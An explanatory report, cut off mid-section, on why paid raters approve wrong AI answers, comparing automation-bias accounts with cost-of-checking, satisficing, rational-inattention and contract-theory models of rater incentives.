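# Over-acceptance of AI answers by paid raters: bias, or a sensible response to checking costs and pay?

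## What raters are asked to do, and two explanations of their mistakes

Over-acceptance means approving an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people to judge, compare or correct what the models write. They use those judgements to train the models and to measure how good they are. This report calls the people who do this work raters; other names include annotators, labelers and evaluators. When a rater approves a wrong answer because it reads well, the company's data labels that answer as good.

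Researchers have mostly explained such mistakes as a bias in which people defer to machines, or to confident prose, without noticing. A rival explanation is that accepting a plausible answer may be sensible, because checking it takes time and effort and often earns the rater nothing extra. The difference matters in practice because warnings and training are natural remedies for a bias but do little for a rater if checking isn't worth the time.

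### The rating task

A rater reads a prompt, which is the question or instruction that a user gave the model, and one or more of the model's answers. The rater then applies written guidelines on what counts as a good answer and enters a verdict. The verdict may be an approval or rejection, a score, a choice between two answers, or a corrected text.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, includes a sample of the raters' screen. The page has a Submit button, a Skip button, a page counter and a running total of the time spent. Underneath, the page shows an instruction to summarize a news article, the model's summary, and a scale from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to do the rating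 and revised their instructions as the project went on.

To learn whether the summary is faithful, the rater has to compare it with the article. A factual claim may need a web search, and code may need a test run. The verification cost is the time, effort and money this checking takes. A rater can enter a 6 and press Submit without doing any of it.

People worry about the 6 because of how it is used in training. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes in three stages. Raters compare pairs of answers or score single ones. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high predicted verdicts. The reward model scores far more answers than people could read,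 so a habit of the raters can spread well beyond the items they saw. If they tend to approve polished errors, the reward model can learn to score polish highly whether or not the content is true.

### Counting the mistakes

A rater can err by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) calls the first error "overreliance" and the second "underreliance". *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) calls them "undercorrection" and "overcorrection" in tasks where people edit a machine's suggestions.

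Take an invented case in which a rater judges 200 answers, 160 of them right and 40 wrong.

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | 152 | 8 (false rejection) | 160 |
| **Answer is wrong** | 18 (over-acceptance) | 22 | 40 |
| **Total** | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The over-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater approves, here 18 out of 40, or 45%. The false-rejection rate is the share of right answers that the rater turns down, here 8 out of 160, or 5%. Overall, the rater is correct on 174 of the 200 answers, or 87%, but somebody who approved all 200 without reading them would be correct on 80%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much checking the rater did, and it becomes a worse one as models improve and wrong answers become rarer.

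Agreement between raters is no better a guide to quality, though companies rely on it because they often have no answer key. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI selected annotators who agreed with one another at a high rate, 76%, while Anthropic's researchers observed 63% among theirs. But two raters who approve everything would agree 100% of the time. Beck and colleagues warn of a milder version of this problem, in which agreement overstates quality because several annotators have seen the same machine suggestion.

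Side-by-side comparisons fit the table less neatly. The closest equivalent to over-acceptance is preferring a wrong answer to a right one. If both answers are wrong and raters can only pick one, their choice doesn't show that both were wrong.

### The case for bias

Automation bias is the habit of using a machine's output as a substitute for looking and thinking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition, by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong advice. Over-acceptance is a commission error.

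The idea and some of the most striking evidence for it come from aviation. In an experiment described in *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges never did. On six occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed the wrong advice 3.92 times on average, and 23.1% of them followed it all six times.

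In a second experiment, Skitka told some students that they must verify every recommendation, added the word "Verify" to the display for some, and gave some a partner to help with monitoring. None of these measures reduced commission errors. Only an explicit lesson on the two kinds of error did, and only from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

Expertise reduces these mistakes but does not prevent them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The radiologists read this kind of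 image for a living, so ignorance of the task does little to explain the mistakes, at least among the senior ones.

Two ideas from psychology suggest how this could happen. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or answer one sees. A rater normally reads the model's answer before forming an opinion, so that answer may become the anchor. The other is dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind (System 1) and a slow, effortful kind (System 2). On this account, the rater finds the answer coherent through fast thinking and never starts the slow thinking that could have caught the error. Language models' fluency, meaning how easily their text reads, could make raters more likely to accept errors, though *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as a plausible concern that the studies it reviews did not test directly.

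Together, these ideas amount to a strong claim that raters hardly consider whether to check, rather than weighing it up and deciding against it. If that is right, raters should still over-accept AI answers when pay is good and checking is easy, and honest effort should do little to prevent it.

Three further studies in Skitka's own report complicate this. Students read about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear plant in which a computer and the ordinary gauges disagreed, but they could plainly see both readings and the reliability of each source. The preference for the computer vanished. In the nuclear version, the average choice was 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer). Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than seeing them and discounting them. Looking took little effort, but it did take some, since the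 joystick task ran without a break. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes the human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias, and notes that the bias seems to vary with task, interface and accountability. Because the bias consists in not looking and varies with the circumstances of looking, it starts to resemble a way of saving effort.

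### Satisficing

The idea of such an economy goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that people know all their options, can work out the consequences of each, and pick the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed that people sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then search until they find an option that leads to a satisfactory one. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers may come one at a time, and he may have to answer each before seeing the next, so he takes the first that reaches that price. In 1956 Simon used the word "satisfice" for this behaviour, in contrast to "optimize".

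A rater might be satisfied with any verdict that looks defensible. If an answer is fluent and has no visible flaw, accepting it immediately looks defensible, so the rater stops checking.

Simon notes that the procedure in his model spares people from having to estimate what further information would cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that later economists often kept the assumption that people maximize and added the cost of thinking to the other costs. These approaches give two versions of the rival explanation. A rater who maximizes should check a little more whenever checking takes a little less effort, while one who satisfices may not change at all until something alters their sense of what is good enough. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who call overreliance a strategic choice, are closer to the economists. In their account, people compare the costs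 and benefits of engaging with a task against those of relying on the machine, perhaps without being aware of it. For example, they point out that people seldom send a suggested auto-reply to an important email to their boss.

The closest precedent for rating work is the survey questionnaire, in which people with limited reasons to care also answer a long series of questions. Jon Krosnick applied Simon's idea to questionnaires in 1991. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) restates his theory, in which a careful answer takes four steps: interpreting the question, searching memory, combining what one finds into a judgement, and translating that judgement into one of the available responses. In weak satisficing the respondent takes all four steps carelessly, while in strong satisficing the respondent skips the memory search and the judgement and picks whatever looks reasonable from the wording.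 According to the theory, shortcuts become more likely as the task gets harder, and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation increase.

Two of the shortcuts Krosnick describes apply almost directly to rating AI answers. People take the first acceptable option in a list, and they agree with assertions regardless of content. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. If the answers had depended only on content, the two figures should have been about equal. A rater who sees an "approve" button under a model's answer is being asked much the same type of question.

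The evidence for the three factors is uneven. In the studies of response order that Krosnick reviews, people with weaker cognitive skills relied more on the order of the options, as the theory predicts, and there are signs that harder questions have a similar effect. But one study found that the effect was no stronger among people who thought the topic unimportant, which Krosnick calls a surprise. Of the three factors, pay would act on motivation, so this result is a reason not to assume that pay will make raters more careful.

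Ghafouri and colleagues apply the survey research to RLHF. They argue that time pressure encourages snap judgements and that some ratings reflect no real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that inconsistent rating can change what a company concludes from its data, but it doesn't measure over-acceptance, because harmfulness ratings can't be checked against an answer key.

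### Three meanings of "rational"

To call over-acceptance rational can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about it are sometimes using different ones.

"Sensible" can mean best for the rater's own interests, which depend heavily on pay. Under a piece rate, the buyer of the ratings pays a fixed sum for each completed task, so every minute of checking lowers the rater's hourly earnings. Under hourly pay with a target time, the buyer pays for the time worked but expects each task to take no more than a set number of minutes, which careful checking may exceed. An accuracy bonus is extra pay for a correct judgement, so the buyer must know the correct answer to at least some of the tasks. Whether checking is worthwhile for the rater depends on how often the model errs, how long checking takes, and how much the rater earns by catching an error. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted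 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave the extreme case of a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. Computing the digit would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize.

A second meaning is the best choice given limited attention, which applies even to a rater who cares only about being right. Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, calls behaviour substantively rational if it suits the person's goals under the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. A rater who approves by habit when approval happens to be the best policy is rational only in the first sense. Simon cites experiments in which people had to predict a random sequence made up of 70% one symbol and 30% another. Always naming the common symbol would have been correct 70% of the time, but people mixed their guesses to match the proportions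 and were correct 58% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a rater who cannot check the 200 answers in the table. Approving everything gives an over-acceptance rate of 100%, but it is correct for 80% of the answers, whereas rejecting a random fifth is correct for only 68%.

Finally, "rational" can mean best for whoever buys the ratings. The buyer of those 200 verdicts wanted to know which 40 answers were wrong, and approving every answer identifies none of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that early work on RLHF for language models found a gap between what researchers wanted and what paid labelers delivered. The labelers may have understood the job and done only as much of it as the pay justified, so the gap does not show that they were confused.

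The bias explanation is therefore a claim about the first two meanings. It implies that a rater with the same pay and the same amount of attention could have done better by their own standards. Evidence that raters check more when checking takes less time or effort, or when errors cost them money, counts against the idea that they never weigh whether checking is worthwhile. But they may still weigh it badly, because a rater can respond to every change in pay and still check far too little.

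## When checking pays: models of the rater's choice

Before calling a rater careless, we need to estimate how much checking would be worth the rater's time. Simple arithmetic gives a first answer, and economists and computer scientists have built fuller models on the same idea.

### The break-even value

Suppose a rater has read an answer, has noticed nothing wrong and will approve it unless a check turns up an error. Checking is worthwhile only if

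> chance the answer is wrong × chance the check finds the error × value to the rater of catching it > cost of the check

A check benefits the rater only when the answer is wrong and the check catches the error. If the answer is right, the rater would have approved it anyway. The break-even value is how much catching one error must be worth to the rater for checking to be worthwhile. It equals the cost of the check divided by the product of two probabilities: that the answer is wrong, and that the check catches the error if there is one.

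In an invented example, a task pays $1 and takes three minutes to read and approve. A rater who only reads and approves completes 20 tasks an hour and earns $20. A full check takes another 12 minutes, in which the rater could have earned $4. If 20% of the answers are wrong and a check finds 70% of the errors, about one check in seven finds an error (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). For checking to pay, each error caught must be worth at least $4 ÷ 0.14, or about $28.57, to the rater. A rater who checks every answer completes four tasks an hour and earns $4 instead of $20.

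The piece rate adds nothing to the $28.57, because raters earn the dollar whether or not their verdict is correct. The value has to come from an accuracy bonus, the risk that an audit question exposes a careless verdict, or the rater's own wish to be right. Without any of these, even a ten-second check is a loss. Some buyers also want a written reason for each rejection, and five unpaid minutes of writing would add $1.67 to the break-even value.

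Faster checking lowers the break-even value considerably. Suppose the AI's answer links to the exact passage it relies on, so that a check takes only two minutes and still finds 70% of the errors. The break-even value then drops to about $4.76. *The Checking Problem* (2026) makes a similar point about AI tools in regulated firms. A tool is worth using even if someone reviews everything when checking an output costs much less than producing it, as when software extracts fields from documents, but not when checking costs nearly as much as making the decision.

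Checking becomes less worthwhile for the rater as the AI system improves. If only 5% of the answers are wrong and a check still takes 12 minutes, catching an error must be worth about $114 for the rater to break even. The rater spends nearly six hours on checking for each error caught, compared with 86 minutes at a 20% error rate. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. If checks found only 35% of them, the break-even value would double to about $229. Accepting answers unchecked therefore becomes more sensible for the rater as the AI improves, even if the remaining errors matter just as much to the buyer.

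The error rate in the inequality should be the rater's estimate for the particular answer, after reading it. A rater should be more suspicious of a clumsy answer than a polished one if polished answers are usually more accurate. But if the AI's wrong answers are polished too, the rater will put too low an error rate into the inequality, even if the rest of the calculation is correct.

### How long to check

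*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search whose length the worker chooses, so a rater isn't limited to 12 minutes or none. It uses a formula from search theory in which the chance of not yet having found an error decays exponentially with time. An average search time of ten minutes fits the example above, because a 12-minute check then finds 70% of the errors. If 20% of answers are wrong, the first moments of checking pay when catching an error is worth more than $16.67, and each further minute finds less than the one before.

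In this model the best checking time is zero below some threshold error rate, and above it grows with the logarithm of the error rate. For a rater who gains $30 from each error caught, the threshold in the example is about 11%. The formula then gives these results:

| Share of answers wrong | Best checking time per answer | Over-acceptance rate | Wrong approvals per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
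| 40% | 12.8 minutes | 28% | 11 |
| 20% | 5.9 minutes | 56% | 11 |
| 10% | none | 100% | 10 |
| 5% | none | 100% | 5 |

As the AI improves from 40% to 20% errors, the rater saves seven minutes per answer but lets through just as many wrong answers. Lijo says that a better AI speeds up the work without reducing the number of errors that get through, until it is good enough that nobody should check it. The over-acceptance rate doubles and then reaches 100%, although the rater follows the same rule throughout. A company that compared its raters' over-acceptance rates from one year to the next could easily mistake the increase for growing complacency.

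The exact pattern depends on the exponential formula. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the logarithmic rule no longer held and the number of escaped errors did not stay constant. But with any curve, a worker who comes to believe that errors are rarer will check no more than before, and usually less.

A worker can misjudge how often the AI errs, and in Lijo's example, underestimating its error rate loses more time than overestimating it. Finding an error takes five minutes on average, while an error that escapes takes ten hours to fix later. A worker who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes per task but causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. The opposite mistake loses about seven minutes. But the 33.5 minutes are often someone else's, so a rater who never hears of the errors again may lose nothing by overestimating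 the AI.

A rater also has to check drafts to correct the belief. In the same example, checking is worthwhile unless the error rate is below 0.85%, and Lijo calculates that a rater would have to find no errors in 352 checked drafts to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. A rater who has stopped checking collects no such evidence and would not notice if the AI got worse.

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer that checked figures in short business briefs, with explicit costs in its instructions. When given the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but near the break-even point it switched between checking everything and checking nothing. When the instructions gave an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before. The experiment has no direct bearing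 on people, but it illustrates how all-or-nothing checking can come from comparing costs.

### Hourly pay and time limits

With an hourly wage, the buyer pays for the time spent checking, so the rater bears only the effort. If 5 cents would compensate a rater for each minute of extra concentration, the 12-minute check costs the rater 60 cents instead of $4, and the break-even value falls from $28.57 to about $4.29. A rater who finds checking tedious and gains nothing from catching errors will still skip it.

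If the buyer sets a target time, a long check can again leave the rater worse off. When the target is five minutes and the rest of the task takes three, a two-minute check requires only effort. A 12-minute check would put the rater ten minutes over the target, and the rater then risks whatever is lost by being slow.

A hard time limit removes options instead of making them less worthwhile. If the task closes after five minutes, raters cannot do a 12-minute check, whatever the bonus. With an average search time of ten minutes, a rater can find 18% of the errors in the two minutes left after reading, so even the most conscientious rater would approve 82% of the wrong answers. A limit on a whole batch lets raters choose how to divide their time. With two hours for 20 answers, they have an hour for checking, enough for five full checks or three minutes on every answer. If all the answers are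 equally likely to be wrong, the short checks are better, finding 26% of the errors instead of 17.5%. Raters would still miss almost three quarters of the errors, however conscientious they are.

### Working alone, checking or not checking

Sometimes a person can ignore the AI's answer and do the task from scratch. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, include this option in a model of a worker who makes two choices: the probability *d* of handing the task to an AI system, and the effort *s* to spend on checking the result. The worker chooses both to maximize

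> U = *b* × *p* − *l* × (1 − *p*) − cost

Here *p* is the chance that the finished task is right, *b* is what the worker gains from success and *l* is what the worker loses from failure. Working alone, the worker succeeds with probability *w*. The AI succeeds with probability *a*. If the worker finds an error in the AI's output, they redo the task themselves, so a task that starts with the AI ends well with probability

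> *a* + (1 − *a*) × φ(*s*) × *w*

The function φ(*s*) is the chance that an effort of *s* reveals an error. Huang and colleagues assume that it is concave, meaning that it rises with effort but ever more slowly, because the first few minutes catch the obvious mistakes. They assume that the cost of checking, *v*(*s*), is convex: each further bit of effort costs more than the last, as the worker moves from rereading to recalculating or asking an expert. If *C* is the cost of doing the task oneself, the net gain from checking is

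> (1 − *a*) × φ(*s*) × [(*b* + *l*) × *w* − *C*] − *v*(*s*)

This is the break-even inequality again, except that the work of correcting an error is now subtracted from the value of catching it. The net benefit of checking is that difference multiplied by the chance of an error and the chance of finding it, minus the cost of the check.

The worker's best choice is always one of three: work alone, use the AI's output unchecked, or use it and check it. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who also bears 30% of the worker's costs. A worker who is poor at spotting the AI's errors loses an expected 1.4 units by using its output unchecked, because the chance of success falls by ten percentage points. This worker does the task alone if that costs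 1.35 units, but uses the AI unchecked if it costs 1.45, for a net gain of 0.05 units. In the second case, the value of the work to the employer falls from about 7.1 units to 4.9.

Huang and colleagues call these jumps phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing. They occur because utility is linear in *d*, so if handing over one task in ten is worthwhile, handing over all ten is better still. The worker knows both success rates and makes no mistakes, so the choice involves no bias. The loss arises because the employer has more at stake than the worker.

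A better AI can make the finished work worse. Suppose a worker doing the task alone succeeds 75% of the time, at a cost of one unit, and the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. Before the improvement, using the AI unchecked would have saved the worker one unit but lost 1.4 through lower accuracy, so the worker did the task alone. After the improvement, the loss is only 0.7, so the worker switches to using the AI unchecked, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

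Quality also falls when workers lack the time or attention to do the task alone, because those who are poor at checking then use the AI's answers unchecked. Quality falls for a wider range of workers if they overestimate the AI, but it can fall even if they don't.

Most raters have a narrower choice than this worker. They can work alone only by writing their own answer before they read the AI's, and a rater who never considers doing that decides only how much to check. With a concave detection function and a convex cost, checking effort rises smoothly from zero as checking becomes worthwhile, a more gradual change than the phrase "phase transition" suggests. Effort jumps only if the first bit of it achieves very little, a case that Huang and colleagues treat as an extension. That case may be common in rating, because reading the first paragraph of a long source usually doesn't show whether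 the AI's answer is right, so a rater may do better to read all of it or none.

The model has so far provided little evidence about behaviour. Huang and colleagues have applied it to data from only one clinician, in what they describe as an illustration. The clinician read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. With the AI, their average time fell by about a third and their success rate fell from 44.7% to 39.5%. The AI alone had a success rate of 36.8%. Huang and colleagues infer from these figures that the clinician's checking found 9.3% of the AI's errors. But they estimate how much the clinician valued success by assuming that the amount of checking was optimal, so the exercise cannot test whether it was.

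### Rational inattention

The models so far deal with how long to check. Rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, also covers what to look at. People can take in only a little of the available information, so what they know when they act depends largely on what they chose to attend to, as Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2023) explain in *Rational Inattention*. The theory places a penalty on attention. In the standard version, the penalty is proportional to the drop in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so it is larger for firm conclusions than for vague impressions.

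A rater might therefore verify a date and a name in an answer and leave seven other claims unchecked. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes similar selective checking in image labelling, where a rational person may check only a few of the possible labels. Some participants in one image-labelling study reported looking at the machine's list of suggestions before looking carefully at the picture. Anchoring would explain that habit, but so would the wish to save effort, because people with a short list know what to look for.

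Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Human and Machine*, work out exactly when attention stops. Let λ be the price of a unit of information, measured against the gain from a correct verdict. If approving a right answer and rejecting a wrong one are equally valuable, the rater pays no attention at all once the chance that the answer is right exceeds

> e^(1/λ) ÷ (e^(1/λ) + 1)

With λ at 0.5, the threshold is 88%. A rater whose initial confidence in the answer is above that approves it without checking. A rater whose initial confidence is between 12% and 88% checks just enough to be correct 88% of the time, regardless of where in that range they started. Lijo's model of checking time has the same plateau, where the AI can keep getting better for a long while without improving the final verdicts.

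In theory, a useful tool can also increase over-acceptance. According to *Human and Machine*, accurate but incomplete information from a machine always improves a person's overall accuracy in this model, but it can make some kinds of error more frequent. For example, if λ is still 0.5 and 30% of answers are right, an automatic filter might remove most of the wrong ones, so that 90% of the remaining answers are right. The rater then approves all of them without looking. Overall accuracy rises from 88% to 97% because the rater no longer rejects any right answers, but wrong approvals per 100 original answers rise from 2.8 to 3.3.

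Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, show that advice can lower the overall quality of decisions, leaving aside the effort it saves, when there are three possible states of the world. They prove that this cannot happen with only two states, such as right and wrong, for a wide class of attention costs. In their three-state example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient whose condition is mild, severe or of a kind that treatment would harm. Without AI, the doctor investigates before deciding. When an AI system perfectly identifies the severe cases, the doctor treats those and neither investigates nor treats anyone else, so mild cases that would have benefited go untreated. The decisions are worth 17.6% less, although the doctor is better off once the saved effort is counted.

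A rater could face the same problem if a tool flagged every glaring error in an answer and the rater stopped reading when it flagged nothing. The subtle errors the rater used to look for would then get through, even though the tool was accurate and the rater understood it correctly.

Chen and colleagues rule out harm in two-state problems, while Huang and colleagues find it in a task with only two outcomes, success and failure. The results differ because the two models treat a person's own work differently. In Chen and colleagues' model, people can gather any amount of information and continue after the advice arrives. In Huang and colleagues' model, doing the task alone takes a fixed amount of effort and has a fixed success rate, so people stop doing it once a substitute that takes less effort is nearly as good. Checking a citation seems closer to the second model, because it is useless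 until the rater has found the right page.

### Satisficing as a stopping rule

A rater who satisfices in the strict sense stops searching once a standard is met, which Simon called the aspiration level, without weighing whether each further step is worthwhile. If the standard is a defensible verdict and a fluent answer already meets it, halving the time a check takes does not change how much the rater checks. If the buyer starts returning verdicts that lack evidence, the standard rises and the rater checks more, even though each check takes as long as before.

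People do seem to search like this in at least some settings. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) used a choice experiment to study how people searched through options as well as what they chose. Most subjects examined the options one by one and stopped when they reached a satisfactory one. They settled for less when each option was harder to evaluate, as a theory of optimal search predicts, but held out for more when there were more options, which that theory does not predict.

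Satisficing is hard to distinguish from optimizing, because a rule that stops at a fixed standard can be the best policy when search is costly. If the standard adjusts whenever the cost changes, the two descriptions are equivalent. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, points out that telling them apart requires knowing what people looked at and in what order, as well as what they chose. A satisficer should choose the last option they examined, unless they examined all of them. The better their best option so far is, the less likely they should be to keep looking. In a side-by-side comparison of two AI answers, a rater who found the first one good enough would hardly read the second. This could show up in a record of scrolling and time spent on each answer, but not in the verdict alone.

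Small changes in checking costs can distinguish between the accounts only if raters can vary how much they check in small steps. Once checking is worthwhile at all, an optimizer would then check slightly more or less after each change, and a rationally inattentive rater would also shift attention towards the claims where a mistake would matter most. If raters can only add or drop large amounts of checking at once, an optimizer responds as abruptly as a satisficer whose standard has changed, so a sudden change in behaviour fits more than one account.

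### What bias and cost each predict

To distinguish any of these from bias, we have to specify which bias we mean. In the strong version, raters approve fluent answers without considering whether to check them. In a weaker version, they weigh whether to check but underestimate how often the AI errs. Raters with the weaker bias would still respond to bonuses and to easier checking, so a researcher who wants to detect it has to compare raters' estimates of the error rate with the true rate.

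Lijo gives an example that fits both explanations. In one experiment, consultants used AI on a task that the researchers had chosen because the AI handled it badly. They finished faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Too much trust in the AI would produce that result, but so would an accurate view of it among people who had little to lose from a mistake, as participants in an experiment may. To separate the explanations, Lijo suggests varying the stakes or telling participants the AI's error rate on the task.

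An experiment can also mislead if its bonus is too small. In the worked example, a sensible rater on a piece rate would ignore a $5 reward for catching an error, because the reward would have to be at least $28.57 to make the 12-minute check worthwhile. If an experiment offered $5 and found no effect, that would not be evidence for or against bias.

The table compares the strong version of the bias explanation with the view that raters weigh the cost of checking. If both predict the same effect from a change, testing that change cannot help decide between them, however large the effect.

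| What changes | Prediction if raters defer without considering a check | Prediction if raters weigh the cost | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check takes less time or effort | Little change, unless the new design also puts the error in plain view | More checking once the cost falls below break-even | No |
| The accuracy bonus goes up | Little change | No change below the break-even value, more checking above it | Only for small bonuses |
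| The time limit gets tighter | More over-acceptance, because raters rely more on first impressions | More over-acceptance, because longer checks no longer fit | **Yes** |
| Raters get more time but no more pay | Little change | Little change, unless the limit was all that prevented checking | **Mostly** |
| The buyer pays for the time spent checking | Little change | More checking, if catching errors is worth something to the rater | No |
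| The AI makes fewer errors | Higher over-acceptance rate, because trust grows | Higher over-acceptance rate, because checks find less | **Yes** |
| Raters learn that the AI's error rate has gone up | Little change at first | More checking straight away, if the new rate is above the threshold | No |
| Raters gain experience with an AI that is usually right | Less checking, out of habit | Less checking, because they expect fewer errors | **Yes** |
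| Raters become more expert in the subject | Less over-acceptance, because more errors stand out | Less over-acceptance, because checks are quicker and find more | **Yes** |

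## Why buyers of ratings get less checking than they want

In the earlier example, a full check costs the rater $4, and checking breaks even when each caught error is worth $28.57. If a missed error costs the buyer $100, both sides could gain from the buyer paying a little over $4 per check. But the buyer can't see whether the rater checked, because an approval looks the same whether the rater spent 12 minutes with the source or none, and a timer shows only how long the page stayed open.

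A worker may put in less effort than the employer wants if nobody can observe it. Economists call this problem moral hazard and model it as a game in which a principal (here the buyer) offers a contract and an agent (the rater) then decides how hard to work. Because the principal can't see the effort, the contract has to tie pay to results. In the standard model that *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) presents, payments also can't be negative. This suits rating work, where a buyer can withhold a bonus or stop sending tasks but can hardly fine anyone.

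### Paying for speed

Buyers also want a large number of verdicts, and verdicts are easy to count. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how to pay for a job when the employer can measure only part of it. In the simplest version of their model, a worker gives attention *t*₁ to one part of the job and *t*₂ to another, and the cost *C* depends only on the total. If the employer pays *a*₁ and *a*₂ for each unit of attention, the worker attends to both parts only if

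> *a*₁ = *a*₂ = *C*′(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

Here *C*′ is the cost of a little more attention. If one part of the job pays better, the worker gives it all their attention. A buyer who can't measure checking pays nothing for it, so any reward for speed draws attention away from checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

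The fixed wage works in their model because they assume people will do some work without extra reward and divide it among tasks as the employer asks. Hourly pay for raters depends on the same willingness.

Piece rates don't always lower quality. For *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (2012), Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues hired 66 temporary workers to pack fundraising letters and fill in a tedious record for each one. Some earned $9 an hour, and others earned $8 plus 20 cents per envelope. The two groups worked at about the same speed, but those on the piece rate made 20 recording errors per 100 envelopes, compared with 49 in the other group. The researchers suggest that workers expect an employer who counts envelopes to notice mistakes too. The piece-rate workers also earned more, about $10.60 an hour, but a separate experiment led the researchers to doubt that gratitude for the higher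 pay explained the lower error rate.

The job lasted only two days, so the workers had little chance to find out what the employer could detect. Raters who work for months can learn which mistakes have consequences. If nobody questions their wrong approvals, they stop seeing the piece rate as a sign of good monitoring, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction should apply again.

### The price of an audited miss

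To make accuracy measurable, the buyer can audit some tasks. Suppose an expert establishes the correct verdict for 5% of tasks, chosen at random. A miss then has a one-in-twenty chance of costing the rater anything. For checking to break even, the penalty for each audited miss must be

> $28.57 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $571

A $571 penalty is almost 29 hours of earnings for a rater who approves everything and makes $20 an hour. The buyer can't impose a fine, so the penalty usually has to be lost future work. But dismissal costs a rater $571 only if the job is worth that much more than the next best option. At $1 per task, a rater who checks everything earns $4 an hour and would lose little by being dismissed.

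Large penalties also affect careful raters. In the example, a full check misses 30% of errors, so even when a rater fully checks every answer, an audit finds a missed error about once every 333 tasks, or every 83 hours. If raters were dismissed for one such miss, even the most conscientious would eventually lose their jobs.

The buyer could instead pay a $571 bonus for each correct verdict on an audited task. This gives the rater the same reason to check, but most of the money goes to verdicts that would have been correct without checking because the AI was right. The bonuses average about $27 per task, while a check costs the rater $4. The buyer pays about $192 for each error caught, so a buyer who loses $100 from each missed error would prefer no checking.

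The bonuses become more expensive as the AI improves. If only 5% of answers are wrong, the bonus for an audited verdict must rise to about $2,286, and the average payment to about $113 per task. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this. Let *p* be the AI's error rate and *W* the payment for a task. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct verdicts and the worker doesn't mind risk, then keeping effort above any fixed level requires

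> average *W* ≥ *C* ÷ *p*

where *C* is now a constant that depends on the effort required. More elaborate pay rules can slow the growth, but the payment still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. The proof covers random audits, audit questions and payment for agreeing with other raters, as long as pay depends only on which verdicts are correct.

Yin and colleagues build on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organization may rationally accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI system because it keeps people engaged.

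### Planting errors

The buyer can avoid this growth in cost by planting errors. Yin and colleagues propose replacing the AI's answer with a wrong one in a small share of tasks, ρ, and paying a bonus *b* only when the worker corrects it. The worker's best effort *e* then satisfies

> ρ × μ(*b*) × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

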